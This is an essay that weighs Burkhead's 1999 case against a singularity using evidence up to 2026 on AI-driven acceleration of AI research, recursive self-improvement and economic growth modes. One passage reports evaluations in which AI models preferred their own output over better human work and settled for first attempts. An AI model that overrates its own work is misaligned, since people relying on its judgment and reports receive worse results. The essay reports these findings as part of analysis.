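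That guess may be wrong. nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observed that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's speedup came in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggested that it was the same one-off gain arriving late. Epoch AI, a research group, also found that capabilities accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. The exception was a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on that setting. This suggests that better training methods explain at least part of the acceleration.

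OpenAI's own records show a sharper acceleration. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed how well 13 OpenAI models predict a fixed sample of the company's code after the first stage of training. The error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Based on the usual relation between computation and error, the decline would be expected to slow.

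In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggested a more ordinary explanation for this than the start of a runaway. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, so when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power that was already available. gw did not claim to know that this was true, only that it was the hypothesis to beat. Other measurements give some support for caution. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no such break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also notes that the measure leaves out the later training that teaches models to solve science problems and write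 code.

Even if AI did cause the doubling at Anthropic, a single doubling is not runaway improvement. Davidson divides the feedback into three stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the evidence suggests the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. The second is less certain, because researchers need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it might limit the speed-up to a few times today's pace. If AI did not cause the recent progress, then the same effort achieved more, which makes the third stage look stronger unless some other input also grew faster.

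Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that "It could still go either way". In the toy model, *r* has probably risen, but nobody knows whether it is above 1. Burkhead's doubt about a runaway therefore remains reasonable. His expectation of an ordinary pace is less well supported, since AI progress has recently sped up by every account here. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, takes a runaway seriously enough to write that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

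### A person plus the software

Burkhead ended his post by predicting that Yudkowsky would realize, within a decade or so, that a programmer and his software together will "always understand philosophy better" than the software can alone. Yudkowsky replied that this would not hold if the software learned to enhance itself, because he would then "no longer necessarily understand the software".

One version of Burkhead's claim is almost impossible to refute, because a person working with a program can always accept its output, so the pair need never do worse than the program alone. But a person who always accepts the output contributes nothing, and overruling a program whose decisions are better makes the result worse. Burkhead's case for keeping people at the centre of progress therefore depends on their continuing to add something of their own.

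People's contribution to mathematics done with AI has shrunk quickly. In March 2026, Filip Stappers was running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on a combinatorial problem and got only partial results until he suggested a particular solver. Later that year, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. It tried 650 ideas without success. When he told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself over a day and a half and found a new lower bound related to the problem. Sumner didn't contribute any number theory. According to Anthropic, he mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going", which seems to have helped Claude get past its initial scepticism. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the result.

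*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a faster method for deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. It refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results. A Claude model found the core algorithm in October with "no human input", and people then worked with the model to improve the presentation. The paper's web page lists how much of the work humans understand as "some parts". Yudkowsky had predicted this sort of gap in human understanding, although he expected it to come from a program that had rewritten itself.

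People still add a lot to work that no program can check. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. The best models scored 65%. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and reported that none met the standard for employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

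That last weakness matters for self-improvement too, because a program that can't recognise the better of two designs may keep the worse one. For now, a person with good judgment can correct such mistakes, so Burkhead's prediction holds for this kind of work. It probably holds for philosophy too, which has nothing like the software that checks mathematical proofs. But these results compare AI with people, and don't measure how much a person adds to a model. They also don't support the word "always", which would require the models' judgment to stay worse than ours however much it improves.

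## Did he deny that radical change was coming?

Burkhead expected more upheaval than many of the people he argued with. On 15 April 1999, two days after setting out his case against genies, he told the list that we were heading for "probably the greatest extinction event in the last 200 million years", and that few humans would survive it. He also thought that anyone who could survive another 20 or 30 years and joined "the right group" would not have to die.

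He had held a similar view for years. In *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, Burkhead (1996) agreed that a "momentous, unprecedented event is imminent". He disliked the word "singularity" because it implied that nobody could understand the event, and he saw no reason to assume that before trying to understand it. His working hypothesis was that everything belongs to "the same causal nexus" and that the same logic applies throughout.

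### Hard life

On the last page of Geniebusters, Burkhead wrote that nanotechnology, a term he used broadly enough to include biotechnology, would leave the economy and the world with "the same basic structure that they have now". He expected it to produce exotic materials, probably a cheaper and cleaner source of energy, and above all human cells and tissues that come ever closer to perfection. Redesigned cells would repair the body, working as an extension of the immune system.

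He thought cells were a much better starting point than Drexler's assemblers. An assembler would pick up atoms with a tiny arm and place them one at a time, whereas in a cell the surrounding molecules guide atoms into position. In *made-to-order cells*, Burkhead (1996) wanted to do with the cell's machinery what Edison had done with electrical machinery. Engineers might design trees whose wood contains graphite fibres, or evolve corals and sponges until they build a structure to order. He argued that cells already contain most of the necessary tools, while Drexler's followers would have to "reinvent the wheel, indeed many wheels".

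Burkhead called the most advanced cells of this kind "hard life" and defined them by three properties. They have a richer model of themselves and their surroundings than natural cells, and can control their own evolution. They use materials that natural cells have no access to, such as Teflon and carbon nanotubes. Their chloroplasts and mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, are more efficient. Hard cells would push natural or "soft" cells into a minor place in the ecosystem, like that of today's anaerobic bacteria, which live without oxygen. This was the extinction he had in mind, and he expected it to be well underway by 2050 and to finish much later, though he had "no idea how long it will take".

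Burkhead thought a version of radical change had already started. He regarded corporations as a form of artificial life and pointed out that they were cutting down the rain forests with chain saws. The forests were losing because, unlike corporations, they can't make plans.

Burkhead's dates do not fit together well. He wrote that death might be avoidable within 20 or 30 years. Three days later he wrote that he was trying to redesign his own cells and that it would take "decades just to make the first steps". The first forecast meant some time between 2019 and 2029, and in 2026 nobody can stop human cells from ageing. On this subject he seems to have been as optimistic as the people he criticised.

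### Clark's question

John Clark, another subscriber, could not see how this differed from a Singularity. He wrote that if extinction for most and an end to death for a few was not a discontinuity in human affairs, he didn't know what was. He called death "the most constant framework in all of civilization".

Burkhead replied on 16 April that this was a good point and that the dispute was partly "a matter of semantics". He granted that the change could count as a discontinuity on a geological time scale. But he argued that an event that looks abrupt from a distance may look smooth close up, and that there would be no break "from a delta-epsilon standpoint". He also corrected Clark about death, saying that violence and new diseases would still kill people even though cells would no longer have to degenerate. He compared this with the previous 200 years, in which most people had stopped dying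 young. He said that had changed society dramatically, but "within an unchanging framework", and that the next step would happen within the same framework.

In November, Clark (1999) told the list in *Re: No Singularity?* that Burkhead's position was not "entirely consistent" and that he couldn't remember how Burkhead had defended it. Burkhead reposted his earlier reply, adding that he had never denied that momentous events would come in the next few decades. This time Clark conceded the point about continuity, calling it correct "if a bit pedantic". He explained that when he says a post is going off on a tangent, he doesn't mean "tangent" in the geometric sense. He agreed that a mathematical singularity can never happen in the real world, but thought the asteroid that hit Mexico 65 million years ago had come close, and he expected the same weight of smart machines to do more than dumb rock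 had.

### Continuous but sudden

"Delta-epsilon" refers to the standard mathematical definition of continuity. A quantity is continuous at a given moment if, for any margin ε (epsilon), however small, there is some stretch of time δ (delta) on either side of that moment during which the quantity stays within ε of its value at that moment. A quantity that jumps from 1 to 2 doesn't meet this definition for a margin of one half, because even the shortest stretch around the jump includes values that are too far apart.

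Suppose an economy's output doubles every week, so that after *t* weeks it is 2ᵗ times its starting level. To keep output within 1% of its present level, we can take δ to be about 2.4 hours. A smaller margin needs a smaller δ, but one always exists, so the growth is continuous. After 52 weeks, output has still multiplied by 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion. An economy that doubles every 15 years, as the world economy roughly does, takes about 11 weeks to grow by 1%. Both economies grow continuously, because the definition sets no minimum length for δ.

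Even some ordinary changes are discontinuous. A population grows by whole people, so it jumps with every birth, but nobody considers each birth a break in history. We can therefore learn very little about whether a change is drastic from whether it is continuous.

A smooth trend can also cross a dangerous threshold. In April 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that human power had been building for fifty thousand years, so its growth was not sudden. He worried about the point at which destroying the planet would no longer take a deliberate and extremely expensive effort, and could instead happen by accident in one laboratory. The cost of destruction might fall gradually past that point without anyone noticing.

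Vinge's version of the Singularity didn't need a discontinuity either, since nothing in it had to become infinite. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge wrote that the name's greatest weakness was probably its suggestion that something would. He had borrowed the name for the idea of a place where a smooth, simple model fails and we need a more complicated one. He reduced his thesis to the claims that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that the progress that follows would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He thought the transition would be very fast, but he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

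Burkhead's hypothesis of a single causal nexus comes closer to Vinge's real claim, because it is about what we can understand. But events can follow familiar laws and still be unpredictable. The weather, for example, follows known physics, but nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon three months from now.

### Would nanotechnology keep pace with everything else?

Burkhead needed a claim about speed, and he made one when he forecast that nanotechnology would advance at the same rate as technology in general. He introduced this forecast on his home page by calling nanotechnology "commensurable with other technologies". In geometry, two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits into both a whole number of times. Burkhead seems to have meant that nanotechnology can be measured on the same scale as other technologies and therefore has no special power to advance faster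 than they do.

One difficulty is that technologies improve at different rates. Dan Fabulich, who also criticised the site that November, noted that programs from 1990 ran hundreds, if not thousands, of times as fast on newer computers. Cars and houses had not improved at anything like that rate. If nanotechnology improved as quickly as computers had, as Brown expected, it would match one existing technology but still improve far faster than most others.

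Robert Bradbury (1999), in *Re: No Singularity?*, attacked the premise. Making microelectronics takes machining, grinding, crystal growth and other separate technologies. He argued that nanotechnology, in which he included biotechnology, is "the only technology that can assemble nanotechnology factories". He concluded that we can fairly compare it only with technologies that replicate themselves. Self-replication affects how fast production can grow. A factory that makes only chips adds the same number every year, but if it also builds one copy of itself a year, and the copies do the same, there are about a thousand factories after ten years.

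Burkhead answered the same afternoon with his comparison to Newton's third law. He did not address the point about factories, although it bears directly on the rate he had forecast.

Burkhead could have given a better answer. Brewers have used self-copying cells for thousands of years. Yeast can double in a couple of hours, but beer production doesn't, because a brewery also needs barley, tanks and customers, which yeast doesn't make. By Bradbury's own rule this comparison is fair, and it favours Burkhead. To answer it, Bradbury needs machines that also make the tanks, which raises again the question of how much a self-copying box would have to contain. But Burkhead can't use the same defence for hard life, because he expected it to live in the wild, where it wouldn't need tanks.

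Burkhead recognized that designing artificial life and waiting for it to spread are separate problems. His difficulties with his own cells are some evidence that the design would be slow. On the spread, he argued against the idea of "grey goo", an imagined swarm of self-copying machines that eats everything in its path. He said that bacteria stop at the edge of the petri dish because every organism can eat only certain things and grow only so fast, and that any free-living replicator would be "biological" in a general sense and face the same constraints. Yudkowsky mocked this in a skit in which goo has eaten three major cities and Burkhead announces that, if it replicates, it must be alive.

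Yudkowsky's serious reply was that a submarine and a fish face the same constraints too, yet the submarine can outswim the fish. He argued that goo would only need constraints "sufficiently weaker" than ours. Burkhead had already agreed that hard life would have the advantage over soft life, so the constraints were no reason to expect hard life to replace soft life slowly. He had also said that hard organisms would change themselves instead of waiting for natural selection. Vinge had given much the same reason for expecting a runaway.

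Answering Burkhead's reply to Clark on 16 April, Michael Lorrey predicted that nanotechnology would cut the time the economy takes to double from 15 years to "just a few years or less", while population levelled off in the most advanced countries. With a constant population, an economy that doubled every three years would make the average person about a thousand times richer after 30 years, compared with four times richer if it doubled every 15. But Lorrey also said that earlier booms had faded when they reached the limits of the labour supply. A level population would hold back this boom too unless machines did the work, and Burkhead doubted that they could do all of it.

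Lorrey was relying on Hanson's research into whether such accelerations had happened before. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, described economic history as a sequence of exponential growth modes, and suggested that the next might double the economy in anything from one month to four years. Hanson (1998) later revised the estimate in the May 2000 version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which put the doubling time at about 224,000 years under hunting, 909 under farming and 6.3 under industry, which he thought had not yet fully taken over. If the next mode brought a similar acceleration, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, it would grow by a larger factor in six years than it had in the previous two million, though every curve in the model is continuous.

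The forecast rests on very few past transitions, and on population estimates that become guesswork in the distant past. When Hanson fitted this model, his preferred one, to data from before 1900, it predicted 22-fold growth in the twentieth century, but actual growth was 37-fold. His explanation of the pattern is more useful here than his figures. He says processes that grow faster than the economy "almost always slow down" as they run up against its size, but very rarely one transforms the whole economy. Burkhead was betting that nanotechnology would slow down like most of them. That is a reasonable bet, but commensurability doesn't rule out nanotechnology being an exception.

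### What would have counted against the framework?

Clark finally objected that a framework able to survive the end of death would have to hold "everything conceivable and everything inconceivable", which would make the word "framework" meaningless or useless. This goes slightly too far, because Burkhead did say what the framework contains. In biology, he listed limits of time, space and energy, a niche for each species, and an arms race between predators and prey. In economics, he held that everything costs something. In *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, Hanson (1996) quoted Burkhead's prediction that molecular factories would still have investors, elaborate buildings and employees with "rare and expensive skills". Hanson agreed about costs, and advised people to specify which price would be much smaller than which other instead of saying "effectively zero price".

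Some of these claims could turn out false. If anyone could copy a working factory at home without hiring a specialist, Burkhead would have been wrong about the buildings and the skills. His predators and prey might disappear too. In a 1996 essay, Vinge imagined superhuman minds that merge and divide as their work requires, so that losing a competition would no longer mean death. Like Burkhead, Vinge took corporations as a model for future life, but he was struck by how much of a failed company's knowledge survives.

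The limits of time, space and energy, by contrast, hold in every future that anyone on the list described, including Clark's, and they held throughout the past. By Hanson's figures, the world economy took about a century to double in 1750 and takes about 15 years now, so Burkhead's framework remained "unchanging" while growth became more than six times as fast. It could presumably still hold after another acceleration of that size or a much larger one.

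An economy that doubled every few weeks would seem to refute Burkhead's forecast about the rate of progress, but he never specified the rate of "technology in general". If nanotechnology sped up everything else, it would still be advancing at the general rate. Vinge was more willing to say what would change his mind. He named persistent technological unemployment and a shift from deterministic software engineering to biology-like methods as signs that the Singularity was approaching. Repeated disasters in large software projects would suggest that it might never come.
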